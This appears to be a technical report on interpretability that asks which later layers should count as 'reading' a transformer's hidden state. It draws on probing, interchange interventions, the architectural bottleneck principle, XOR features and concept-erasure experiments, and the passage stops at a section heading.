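# Whether the next block or the whole remaining network should decide what a hidden state encodes

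## What does it mean for later layers to read a hidden state?

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs. A network is made of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. The list at a given layer is the network's hidden state there, either for one token (a word or a piece of a word) or for all the input's tokens together. Much of the field consists of claims about what hidden states encode. For example, researchers might claim that a language model's state at some layer encodes the sum of two numbers in the prompt, or whether the subject of a sentence is plural. They rely on such claims when they explain a model's answers, monitor the model for a concept or edit its behaviour.

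It is hard to say what a hidden state "encodes", because it may hold thousands of numbers and a sufficiently elaborate rule can assign almost any meaning to them. Under one proposed test, a hidden state encodes a variable only if the network's own later layers can read the variable, meaning that they can take the hidden state as input and compute something that depends on it. The result can differ depending on whether the layers doing the reading are the next component, the next few, or everything up to the output.

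### From one layer to the next

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a 2021 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Nelson Elhage and colleagues described a transformer as a set of components that share one channel, the residual stream, which holds a vector at each token position. Two kinds of component alternate: attention moves information between positions, then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Each component takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output back to the stream.

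A block, in what follows, is one such component, either attention or MLP. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) uses the word in the same way, though many papers use it for a full layer that contains both. If x is the stream on entering a layer, the layer computes

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. Blocks add and do not overwrite. The stream at any depth therefore equals the embeddings of the input tokens plus the sum of everything that earlier blocks have written, a decomposition on which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) bases its account of transformer computation. (It leaves aside the normalisation steps that rescale the stream.) An early block's contribution stays available unless some later block cancels it, so the block that picks a variable up may sit one step after the block that wrote it, or thirty.

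*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes this reading at the level of single neurons. An MLP neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream x, a = r·x, where r holds the weights. It then applies a nonlinear function g and adds g(a) times a fixed vector w back into the stream. The unembedding matrix reads the stream last, turning its final state into a score for each possible next token.

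We can study what a hidden state encodes by cutting the network at a layer, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does for language models. The cut splits the network into a function F, which turns the input x into the hidden state h = F(x), and the remaining network R, which turns h into the output y = R(h). When h belongs to a single token position, R also takes in the states at the other positions. In the simplest experiments, those states keep their original values at the layer of the cut.

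### Present, extractable, used

The claim that h encodes a variable v can mean three things. The weakest is presence, which means that some function, however complicated, recovers v from h. Extractability means that a function from a stated class, such as weighted sums, recovers it. Use means that the rest of the network depends on v as h carries it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinctions in *Use and usability*, a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. They also ask whether the information matters for the system's goals.

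Their standard example of information that is present but hard to extract comes from the eye. The signals that leave the retina carry enough information to identify an object, but the visual system has to process them much further before a linear decoder could identify it. To separate extractability from use, they describe a person who watches a field of moving dots and judges which way the field drifts as a whole. The person's nervous system carries the directions of many single dots and clusters. All of this information is potentially usable, but perhaps only some of those states contribute to the judgement. Finding out which ones do requires an intervention. For example, when experimenters manipulated a motion area in monkeys' brains, the monkeys' judgements changed.

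Researchers usually measure extractability with a probe, a small model trained to predict v from h while the network's own weights stay fixed. The simplest probe is a linear readout, which predicts v from a weighted sum of activations, possibly with a threshold. What a probe finds depends on what it can compute, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each take the value 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network stores both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The best linear prediction from h explains half the variance of each feature, however small p is. A decoder that can apply ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, recovers f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). It makes an error only when both features are on, which happens with probability p², so at p = 0.01 it explains 99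 per cent of the variance.

The number h is the same in both cases. Each neuron in an MLP block also computes a nonlinear function of a weighted sum, so a purely linear probe can score poorly on something that a single neuron in the next MLP block could detect.

### Why presence settles little

Asking only whether the information is in the hidden state doesn't avoid the argument about decoders, because for language models the answer is nearly always yes. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that decoder-only transformers, the architecture of GPT-style models, are almost surely injective, meaning that two different prompts never give the same hidden state at the last token.

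Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the network's weights. Every component of the network is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so the distance is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. They construct weights at which the distance is not zero, so the weights that give the two prompts identical states form a set of measure zero, and random initialisation lands in it with probability zero. They also show that gradient descent almost surely does not move the weights into that set in any finite number of steps.

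They also looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found none at any layer of any model they tried. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts whose states were closest together and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. They again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. Their algorithm, SipIt, recovers a prompt from its hidden states. Given the states at every position of one layer, it works through the positions in order, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, in 28 seconds on average.

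Anyone who could compute v from the prompt could therefore also compute it from the hidden state, by first recovering the prompt. This is true of the number of vowels in the prompt, and of the solution to a chess problem the prompt describes, whether or not the model can play chess. It holds for random weights as well as trained ones, so the presence of v in a hidden state can't distinguish a network that has learned a task from one that has learned nothing. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) had already argued that if a model's representations hold as much information about an attribute as the sentence itself does, probing makes sense only under some limit on the probe.

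The theorem concerns real numbers, while computers round, although Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with weights compressed to four or eight bits either. An engineer can also force a collision, for instance by giving two vocabulary items the same embedding. Even when hidden states differ, the difference may be too small to be of practical use to a later block. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' hidden states was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last. Presence still fails as a criterion despite these limits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) even sketches an extension of the proof to output distributions, under which the model's next-token probabilities would also determine the entire prompt.

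Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason, and they think this gives probing a sound foundation. But it also means that a strong enough probe is bound to succeed, so we learn little about the network from its success.

### Testing use by swapping parts of hidden states

To test whether later layers use the information in a hidden state, researchers change the state and observe the effects. Their standard tool is the interchange intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a general definition and works through a toy task in which the input is a row of four shapes. The correct output is True if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. It is False if only one pair matches.

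An obvious algorithm computes whether the first two shapes are equal (A), then whether the last two are equal (B), and checks whether A and B agree. Geiger and colleagues also built a small network for the task by hand. Its input represents each shape as two numbers, (0.682, 0.333) for a triangle and (−0.812, 0.456) for a square. In the first hidden layer, four neurons detect differences within the first pair of shapes, and four others do the same for the last pair. If the shapes in a pair are equal, all four of that pair's neurons are zero. If a triangle is followed by a square, two of the four have values of 1.494 and 0.123.

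The base input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, for which A is true, B is false, and the output is False. The source input is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, for which B is true. We run the network on both, then run it on the base input again, this time overwriting the four neurons for the last pair with their values from the source run, which are all zero. The matching step in the algorithm sets B to true and leaves A unchanged, so its output becomes True. The network also outputs True.

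One match is weak evidence, because a wrong assignment can also produce one. If someone had wrongly assigned B to the other four neurons, swapping those in from the same source would put the network in the state for two unequal pairs, and it would again output True, but for the wrong reason. A different source (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, triangle) exposes the mistake, because the swap changes nothing in the network and its output stays False, while the algorithm's output changes to True. Researchers therefore run many interchanges and report the share in which the network and the algorithm give the same output, called the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For the correct assignment, Geiger and colleagues tested all 81 possible inputs made from three shapes with every possible source, and IIA was 100 per cent. When interventions on a network and on a simpler algorithm have matching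 effects like this, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

Trained networks seldom keep a variable in neurons of its own. Researchers then look for an alignment map φ, an invertible function that re-describes the hidden state as a new vector of the same length, in which one group of coordinates stands for A, another for B and the rest for nothing in the algorithm. The interchange happens in the new coordinates, and the inverse map turns the result back into a hidden state:

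h_new = φ⁻¹(A-part of base, B-part of source, rest of base)

The remaining network then runs on h_new as it would on any other state. Distributed alignment search keeps the network's weights fixed and trains φ by gradient descent so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's. The original version used a rotation of the activation space as φ and found the A-and-B algorithm in a network that had learned the shapes task from examples.

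### A dilemma and a proposed way out

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that we should neither require φ to be linear nor allow it to be any invertible function. If φ has to be linear, the test may miss variables that a network encodes in some other way, and they cite a growing list of such cases. If φ may be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions, including that hidden states are injective, some φ matches any network to any algorithm that gives the right answers, so a perfect IIA is uninformative. Such a match is a gerrymandered encoding, because it comes from φ rather than from the network. One can trade φ's complexity against its accuracy, but they find no principle for deciding how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, and they point out that the older debate over how powerful a probe should be ended without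 one too.

The proposed solution is to judge a hidden state by the decoder the network already contains, so that researchers need not decide whether a linear decoder or a ten-layer one is fairer. Baker and colleagues make the underlying point that a format is usable only relative to some user. An encrypted file represents its contents for whoever holds the key. In the same sense, a person's retina could represent objects for that person, whose brain contains the specialised decoder, but not for an eavesdropper with less computing power. On this view, a variable that only a contrived map can extract does not count as encoded, because no part of the network computes that map. The closest published proposal is probably Pimentel and colleagues' rule that a probe should have the same architecture as the component under study.

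The network remaining after an early layer is itself a deep nonlinear function, and it may be expressive enough that the gerrymandered encodings would count again.

### What the proposal leaves open

Anyone testing whether the network's own later layers can read a hidden state has to choose how many blocks make up the reader, whether the reader keeps its learned weights, and what counts as a successful reading. None of the works above sets out these choices together. The ordering is this report's own, used to compare experiments that their designers did not plan as rivals.

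In the shapes network, what a state encodes depends on how many later layers count as the reader. If we move the interchange one step back, to the input, and replace the last two shapes with those from the source, the output again matches the algorithm every time. With the whole network as reader, the input therefore already "encodes" whether the last two shapes are equal, even though no computation has compared them yet. A linear readout can detect equality at the hidden layer but not at the input. At the hidden layer, the four neurons for the last pair sum to zero exactly when the shapes are equal. At the input, no weighted sum with a threshold can separate equal pairs from unequal ones. Whatever the weights, the scores for triangle–triangle and square–square add up to the same total as those for triangle–square and square–triangle, so the equal pairs cannot all fall on one side of the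 threshold and the unequal pairs on the other. Neuroscientists often consider only the next stage, and Baker and colleagues note that they call information "explicit" when one further plausible stage of neural processing can access it.

A reader also has weights, which can be frozen at the values the network learned or trained afresh to extract v. A frozen reader shows what this network does with h, while a retrained one shows what its architecture could do. The results can differ sharply. Pimentel and colleagues found that a newly trained attention head could extract most of a sentence's syntax tree from the hidden states of the language model BERT, while none of BERT's own frozen heads computed attention weights that looked much like the tree. The choice matters more for longer readers. Retraining one head gives a modest probe, but retraining thirty layers gives a large network whose input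 determines the whole prompt, so it would probably recover many variables that the original network never computes. Freezing the weights prevents this, but an interchange test still leaves the alignment map free, and a map that is too powerful can cause the same problem.

Methods also differ in what counts as a successful reading. An interchange succeeds when the output changes as the algorithm predicts, whereas a probe succeeds when it recovers the variable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) documents cases in which steering the output works but decoding the answer fails. It studies function vectors, which researchers add to a hidden state to make a model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital. Across 72 pairings of a model with a task, the logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate hidden state, could decode the answer in 61, and a trained linear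 version of the lens added one more. In the remaining ten, the vector steered the output although neither lens could decode the answer. A small nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of them. Every decoder failed in the other five, which may mean only that nobody had tried the right one.

Shi and colleagues give a general reason to expect such cases, which is that a later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value as accurately as a probe must. The opposite mismatch also occurs. Baker and colleagues point out that neurons holding something in working memory can perform that function without visibly affecting behaviour, if what they hold turns out not to be needed. A changed output does not prove ordinary use either, since Sutter and colleagues argue in *Parasite Features* that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account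 of a network.

The number of layers counted as the reader also limits this choice. A single block in the middle of a network only adds to the residual stream and doesn't produce an answer, so a test that treats the next block as the reader must measure success inside the network.

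## What can the next block read?

In most current models, a block begins by normalising the hidden state. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the state's numbers, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale to each coordinate. The division removes the vector's overall size, so doubling every number in the state would not change the input the block receives. Differences in direction are mostly preserved. The next block therefore cannot read a variable that the state stores only as its length, though a probe trained on the raw state could find it.

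The block then applies linear maps. In attention, each head multiplies the state at every position by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another's key gives a score. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

*Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) explains that a layer with h heads usually projects the hidden state down to 1/h of its dimensions for each head. In the standard version of BERT, the hidden state has 768 numbers and a head's query has 64, so at least 704 independent directions in the state have no effect on that query. The paper proves that if a head has at least as many dimensions as the input has tokens, and the token states are linearly independent, some choice of query and key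 matrices produces any pattern of positive attention weights. A narrower head cannot produce every pattern. In its counterexample, two tokens have the one-number states 1 and 0. The second token's scores are all zero whatever the weights, so its attention always splits evenly between the two tokens.

We can sometimes tell what a trained attention head's linear maps pick out. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a model's weight matrices into simpler components. Two components of a key matrix in layer 2 respond to opening brackets and similar delimiters, such as opening quotation marks. A query in the same layer seems to depend partly on information about a closing angle bracket that attention supplied in the previous layer.

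Each neuron in an MLP block starts from a single weighted sum of the normalised state, so it responds only to how far the state lies along one direction. The whole block can compute more complex functions of the state because it adds up the outputs of thousands of neurons that respond to different directions and switch on at different thresholds. Attention is also nonlinear because each score multiplies numbers read from one position by numbers read from another.

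### XOR, which a neuron's input misses and a block can compute

Suppose a hidden state linearly encodes two binary features, a and b. Their exclusive or (XOR) is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No linear readout can detect the XOR, for the same reason that none could detect equal shapes at the input of the shapes network. A linear readout can get at most three of the four cases right, for instance by detecting "a or b". A score of 75 per cent on balanced data is therefore no evidence that the XOR is linearly readable.

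Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute it:

| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In a transformer, one neuron is enough to make the XOR of two bits a and b linearly readable, because the residual stream still carries a and b after the block. A linear readout can then combine them with the neuron's output as a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1).

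Before the block, the XOR counts as encoded if the reader is a whole MLP block with retrained weights, but not if it is the weighted sum that enters one neuron. The whole-block standard is lenient, because a state that cleanly encodes 1,000 features would also count as encoding all 499,500 of their pairwise XORs, along with every other logical function of each pair.

However, a linear probe's high accuracy on features a and b doesn't guarantee that the next block could combine them. A threshold on a feature's readout may separate "on" from "off" even if the readout's value varies a lot within each group. Shi and colleagues report a result by Hänni and colleagues that for some pairs of features that are linear only in this weak sense, no MLP layer can make even "a and b" linearly separable.

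### Is the XOR encoded if nothing uses it?

Some trained language models seem to compute XORs that they have no obvious use for. In the forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024), Sam Marks set out to refute this claim but ended up agreeing with it. Marks took true and false statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", negated half of them, and put either "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front. Two of the features were whether the text began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". A model hardly needs to know whether exactly one of these is true to predict the next word, yet linear probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B classified the XOR almost perfectly on held-out statements.

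Marks then shuffled the model's weights, which destroys what it has learned but keeps the general statistics of the weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but on their XOR they did no better than the 75 per cent baseline, so training contributed to the original result. Others had less success reproducing that result. In the comments on Marks's post, one researcher reported at most 75 per cent on a similar XOR in an internal model, and another got above 75 per cent in the small model Pythia-70m only at the last layer and at one point in training.

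Marks tentatively favored the explanation that the model computes many useful features, each slightly correlated with some logical function of *a* and *b*, and that a probe adds up these weak signals. A commenter proposed that the model computes *a* slightly differently when *b* is present, for example because the attention heads that fetch both have to divide their attention. A probe could detect such a systematic difference even if no later layer responds to it.

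*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) shows that such by-products can easily arise. Newgas trained a layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons on 100 binary inputs, three of them on at a time, so that a linear readout could recover the "and" of every pair. Each neuron developed a positive or negative weight on every input, with no apparent pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to the signs of their weights. Different weighted sums of the groups' outputs give "and", XOR and every other logical function of the pair, with some noise from the other inputs. Training the readout on top of a frozen random layer gave a similar pattern.

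This seems to conflict with Marks's shuffled model, in which the XOR disappeared, probably because Newgas's inputs were clean and sparse, while features in a shuffled language model may not be. Another commenter on Marks's post passed made-up binary vectors through ten random ReLU layers and found readable XORs only when the input contained many copies of each feature.

A linear probe for an XOR can thus succeed because an earlier block happened to mix two features. A neuron in the next block could read the result, but the probe's success doesn't show that any neuron does. Marks would normally say that a model "linearly represents" a feature only if the model also uses the feature's direction, but dropped that condition for the post. If "encoded" should tell us something about how a network works, the stricter usage seems better. A researcher would then have to show that later neurons or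 heads respond to the XOR.

Unused XORs can still mislead probes. If b is always 0 in a probe's training data, a XOR b is identical to a there, but the two give opposite answers whenever b is 1. Marks expected such probes to generalise much worse than they usually do. Newgas partly explains why they do better. In the worked example, reading out the XOR takes weights about 2.4 times as large overall as reading out a single input, so the usual penalties on large weights push the probe towards a rather than the XOR.

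### A probe with the same shape as the component

Pimentel and colleagues let the network itself settle which functions a probe may compute. They call their rule the architectural bottleneck principle, under which a probe "should look exactly like the component" whose access it measures. They contrast it with three older rules:

- Probes should be linear, because a network's job is to make information linearly separable for its final layer.
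- Probes should be as complex as necessary to extract everything the representation contains.
- Probes should be as simple as possible without losing accuracy.

The linear rule is a special case of this principle. A model's final layer is usually a linear map followed by a softmax, so a probe that copies it is a linear probe. The principle calls for a different probe for an attention head in the middle of the network.

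To measure what a component could extract, they use a quantity called V-information:

I_V(R → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | R)

Here R is the hidden states, A is the attribute of interest, and V is the set of predictors that the component's architecture can express with some choice of weights. H_V(A | R) is the uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains when the best predictor in V has access to R, and H_V(A) is the uncertainty without that access. If V includes the ideal predictor, the difference H_V(A) − H_V(A | R) equals the ordinary mutual information between R and A. With a smaller V the two can differ greatly, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes for linear predictors and highly nonlinear encodings.

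Pimentel and colleagues applied the principle to syntax. They chose attention heads because these are the only components of a transformer that can look at several words at once. The attribute was the sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it modifies, such as an adjective to its noun. Their attentional probe computes attention weights just as a head does. If r_i is the hidden state of word i, and K and Q are the key and query matrices, then

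α_ij = (K r_i) · (Q r_j)

w_ij = exp(α_ij) / Σ_j′ exp(α_ij′)

The probe treats w_ij as the strength of a link between words i and j. The probability of a tree is the product of the weights of its links, divided by the sum of the same products over all possible trees:

q(tree | r) = Π_(i,j) in tree w_ij / Σ_tree′ Π_(i,j) in tree′ w_ij

The denominator sums over far too many trees to list, but a theorem from graph theory gives an efficient way to compute it. K and Q start at random values, and training adjusts them to make the correct trees probable. Each query and each key has 64 numbers, as in the models themselves.

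They tested three language models on English: a multilingual version of BERT and two close relatives, RoBERTa and ALBERT. A more powerful neural parser supplied the estimate that a sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The attentional probe extracted most of that at each model's best layer:

| Model | Best layer | Bits extracted | Share of 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
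| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |

For comparison, they also trained a more constrained probe in which K and Q had to be the same matrix, as in earlier "structural" probes for syntax, so its score for a pair of words is the same in both directions. It extracted at most 23 bits in English, so using only this probe would have underestimated what a head could read by at least 5 bits.

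The attentional probe could not extract most of the syntax tree from an untrained transformer with BERT's architecture. A test of only whether the hidden states contained the syntactic information could not have distinguished this network from trained BERT. Training had put syntax into a form that a single attention head can read.

The significance of the probe's success depends on its using the same K and Q for every sentence. The English sentences averaged 15 words, and by the reasoning behind Bhojanapalli and colleagues' theorem, a head with 64 dimensions could fit almost any attention pattern on one such sentence. Only performance on sentences outside the training data shows that the hidden states have a consistent format.

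### What BERT's own heads compute

Pimentel and colleagues also put the attention weights computed by BERT's frozen heads into the tree formula, and scored the resulting trees by the share of words linked to the right parent. No head's weights strongly resembled a syntax tree, and every head scored far below the trained probe. Both tests used the same hidden states and architecture, so the difference came from the weights. The trained probe's score is therefore only an upper limit on what a head reads, and Pimentel and colleagues leave open how close that limit is.

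The frozen test required one head to produce the entire tree, but the authors note that BERT may divide the work among several heads. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes such a division in masked language models like BERT, where one head may attend to adjectives that modify a word and another to direct objects. Combining the frozen heads in a layer would be a fairer test of whether the next block reads syntax.

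Even heads that follow syntactic links may not matter much to the model's predictions. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) intervened on these specialised heads and on random heads, then compared the effects on syntactic predictions. Intervening on the specialised heads had a significantly stronger effect on only one of the two measures. Syntactic information evidently reaches the output by other routes when these heads fail. Probe results are an even weaker guide to behaviour. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared many models and found that a probe's success at recovering syntax trees from a model's hidden states does not reliably predict the model's performance on sentences that test its grammar.

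Frozen and retrained readers can also give different results because the encoding has moved. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn one task and then another, and distinguishes how readable a feature is from how well the later layers currently read it. In its model, each feature has a direction φ in the hidden state, and later layers read it by taking a dot product with a readout vector r. Suppose φ and r start out aligned and learning the second task rotates φ by 60 degrees. If r is frozen, it picks up only half of the signal, and after a rotation of 90 degrees it picks up nothing, which explains why the network now fails at the old task. The failure is repairable if φ does not overlap with other features' directions, because a retrained r then recovers the feature completely. If the rotation makes φ overlap with other features'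 directions, retraining a linear readout cannot remove all the interference.

### What later work has done with the principle

Later work mostly treats the bottleneck principle as one position in the dispute about probes. The 2024 review *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* presents it as an argument for nonlinear probes, on the grounds that a probe that mirrors the model's architecture better reflects what the model can use. The review also presents the opposing concern that an expressive probe can memorise the mapping from hidden states to labels, whichever model it probes.

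Probes that resemble attention heads have become useful for monitoring. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes one that passes the hidden state at each position through a small MLP, scores the results against a learned query vector, and uses a softmax over those scores to weight the positions' contributions to its output. It traces the design to work from 2025. This probe does not follow the bottleneck principle, because its query is the same for every input, whereas a real head computes its queries from the hidden states, and because the MLP makes it stronger than a head. A monitoring probe only has to be accurate, so these differences are acceptable, but its success does not show that any head in the model could extract the same information.

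### When the component is too expressive

The bottleneck principle doesn't limit the size of the component. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently expressive component should be able to extract all the relevant information, and then their principle gives the same answer as the rule that probes should be as complex as necessary. In an appendix, they divide a probe's measured error into four parts: the uncertainty that would remain with any reader, the extra error from the architecture's limits, the extra error from imperfect training, and measurement error. With a single head, the architecture's limits are substantial and training works well, so the score is informative about the architecture. With a reader the size of BERT, they expect the architecture to add little error compared with imperfect training, and they warn that the analysis "may thus be vacuous".

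A single hidden layer with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs, so even one MLP block can decode a wide range of encodings if it is wide enough. Stacking blocks adds to this ability. If we retrained everything after an early layer, the score would therefore depend mainly on the amount of training data and how well the optimiser worked.

Freezing the weights avoids this but changes the measurement, because V then contains only one function. That function doesn't output a guess about a syntax tree, so someone still has to decide how to interpret its output, as Pimentel and colleagues did when they put BERT's attention weights into their tree formula.

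## How many layers can pass before information is used?

A variable can pass through several blocks unread and still decide the output, because blocks only add to the residual stream. This is the main objection to using the next block as the reader. The block that finally reads the variable may also be working on a different token. In "The keys to the old wooden cabinet", a model can determine at "keys" that the subject is plural, but it uses this only at "cabinet", where it chooses between "is" and "are". Attention heads at "cabinet" can retrieve the information because they read the states at their own position and every earlier one, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains. A reader that followed only the token "keys" would miss the choice of verb.

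### A variable that three blocks ignore

Consider a small network whose hidden state has three numbers, v, u and s. The first, v, is 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular. The second, u, is an unrelated feature that is also 0 or 1, and s is a score that starts at 0. Blocks 1, 2 and 3 each add ReLU(u) to s, and block 4 adds 4·ReLU(v). The network outputs "are" if the final score is above 3.5 and "is" otherwise. (The example leaves out attention and normalisation.)

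The final score is 3u + 4v, which is 0 or 3 for a singular subject and 4 or 7 for a plural one, so v alone decides the output. Suppose we take an input with v = 0 and u = 1 and replace v with its value from a plural input:

| | Block 1 adds | Block 2 adds | Block 3 adds | Block 4 adds | Final s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | "is" |
| After the swap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 | "are" |

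Whether the starting state encodes v depends on the reader:

| Reader | Encoded? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Next block, frozen | No | Block 1 adds the same number before and after the swap |
| Next two or three blocks, frozen | No | So do blocks 2 and 3 |
| Next four blocks, frozen | Yes | Block 4 adds 4 instead of 0 |
| Whole remaining network, frozen | Yes | The output changes |
| Next block, retrained | Yes | With new weights, its neuron can compute ReLU(v) |

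The test has to compare what the blocks add to the stream, because the stream itself still contains v after every block. Comparing the streams themselves would count v as used before any block had used it.

Running the next-block reader at every layer would show where the network uses v, because the reader would first find v just before block 4. But v has been the same number in the same place since the start, so the verdict changes only because a different block is reading it. Someone who monitors a model at an early layer usually wants to know what the model will rely on later, and the next-block reader would give them the wrong answer before each of the first three blocks.

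### How far apart are writers and readers?

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang estimated from the weights alone which components can read each other's output. If W is the matrix through which an earlier component writes to the stream and R the one through which a later component reads from it, their coupling is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C lies between 0 and 1, and for two neurons it is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads.

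GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, which gives 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head. Wang counted a pair as linked if its coupling stood out from that of other pairs the same number of layers apart. Only 102 of the 717 linked pairs were in adjacent layers, and the median distance was five layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block, so even a link between adjacent layers skips an MLP block, and the median link reaches the tenth block after the earlier head.

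The share of pairs that were linked stayed near 6 per cent up to a distance of five layers, then rose to between 11 and 14 per cent from seven layers on. Wang judged each distance by its own standard, so this rise doesn't mean that distant couplings are stronger. Heads in the first layer write in directions that heads in the next seven layers read less than chance would predict, but they couple strongly to heads in the last two layers.

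The weights show which channels exist, but not whether the model uses them on a given input. For neurons, Wang also checked activity on ordinary text. Neuron pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

### Erasing a property and watching it come back

Older work removed information at one layer and looked for it at later layers. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier for a property, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats this many times. They applied INLP to one layer of BERT, ran the remaining layers as usual, and trained a new linear probe at each later layer. The reader in this setup was a stack of frozen layers with a trained probe on top.

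Researchers erased each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from one of BERT's layers, then probed later layers for it. After erasure at any of the first seven layers, the probes scored only 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points below normal. After erasure at the layers beyond those, they scored 16.57 to 46.39 points below. But when the researchers masked the word, so that BERT had to infer it from context, and erased at layer 2, probes at later layers reached only 32.7 to 42.1 per cent, compared with roughly 32 per cent for always guessing the most common tag.

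The difference is probably because a visible word almost determines its own part of speech. Linearly erasing the part-of-speech tag leaves much of the word's identity in place, so later layers can recompute the tag. A linear readout applied right after the erasure would not detect the tag, even though a few more layers could make it linearly readable again.

Elazar and colleagues also measured how each erasure affected BERT's word predictions. When the words were visible, erasing part of speech at layer 11 caused the largest loss, 40.99 points, although probes could recover part of speech at every layer with over 80 per cent accuracy. After an early erasure, later layers can rebuild the information, so the loss could be small even if an early layer normally uses it. The result therefore does not show that BERT carries the information for ten layers before using it.

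The layer where erasure has the most effect also depends on the erasure method. Belrose and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *LEACE*. This time, INLP removed 360 dimensions of BERT's hidden state and had its largest effect at layer 6. They prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average state. Their own method, LEACE, makes the smallest change that meets this condition, and it removed only 17 dimensions. It had little effect until layer 8 and the most at layer 11. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) also favoured the newer methods. In two of its three cases, random projections hurt the model more than INLP did, but this never happened with LEACE.

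To keep later layers from rebuilding the property, Belrose and colleagues erased it at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the eraser for the first layer, ran the next layer on the erased states, fitted a new eraser there, and so on. Fitting all the erasers on the intact model could fail, because each erasure changes the states that later layers receive. They measured how many bits the models needed to predict each byte of text, so lower is better:

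| Model | Intact | Random directions erased | Part of speech erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 |

After scrubbing, Pythia 12B did worse than the 2.66 bits of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. These models clearly rely on linear information about parts of speech. But scrubbing removes that information from every layer at once, so it can't show how many layers the information passes through before it is used. Some of the damage may also be collateral, since an older erasure method raised LLaMA 7B's figure to 3.24 bits. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) found that scrubbing syntax from a translation model only slightly reduced its ability to translate single words, so the method can be fairly selective.

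Later layers can also rebuild something that the output barely needs. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a direction in the small model Pythia-70M that a probe can use to detect memorised text. Removing this direction at the fourth layer cut the signal there from 0.643 to 0.161, and the signal had partly recovered by the sixth. Yet the model still recited the text, and its log-probability for the memorised tokens fell by at most 0.116 nats per token. If a property returns at a later layer, that is therefore only weak evidence that the network uses it.

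### Readers that act only when others fail

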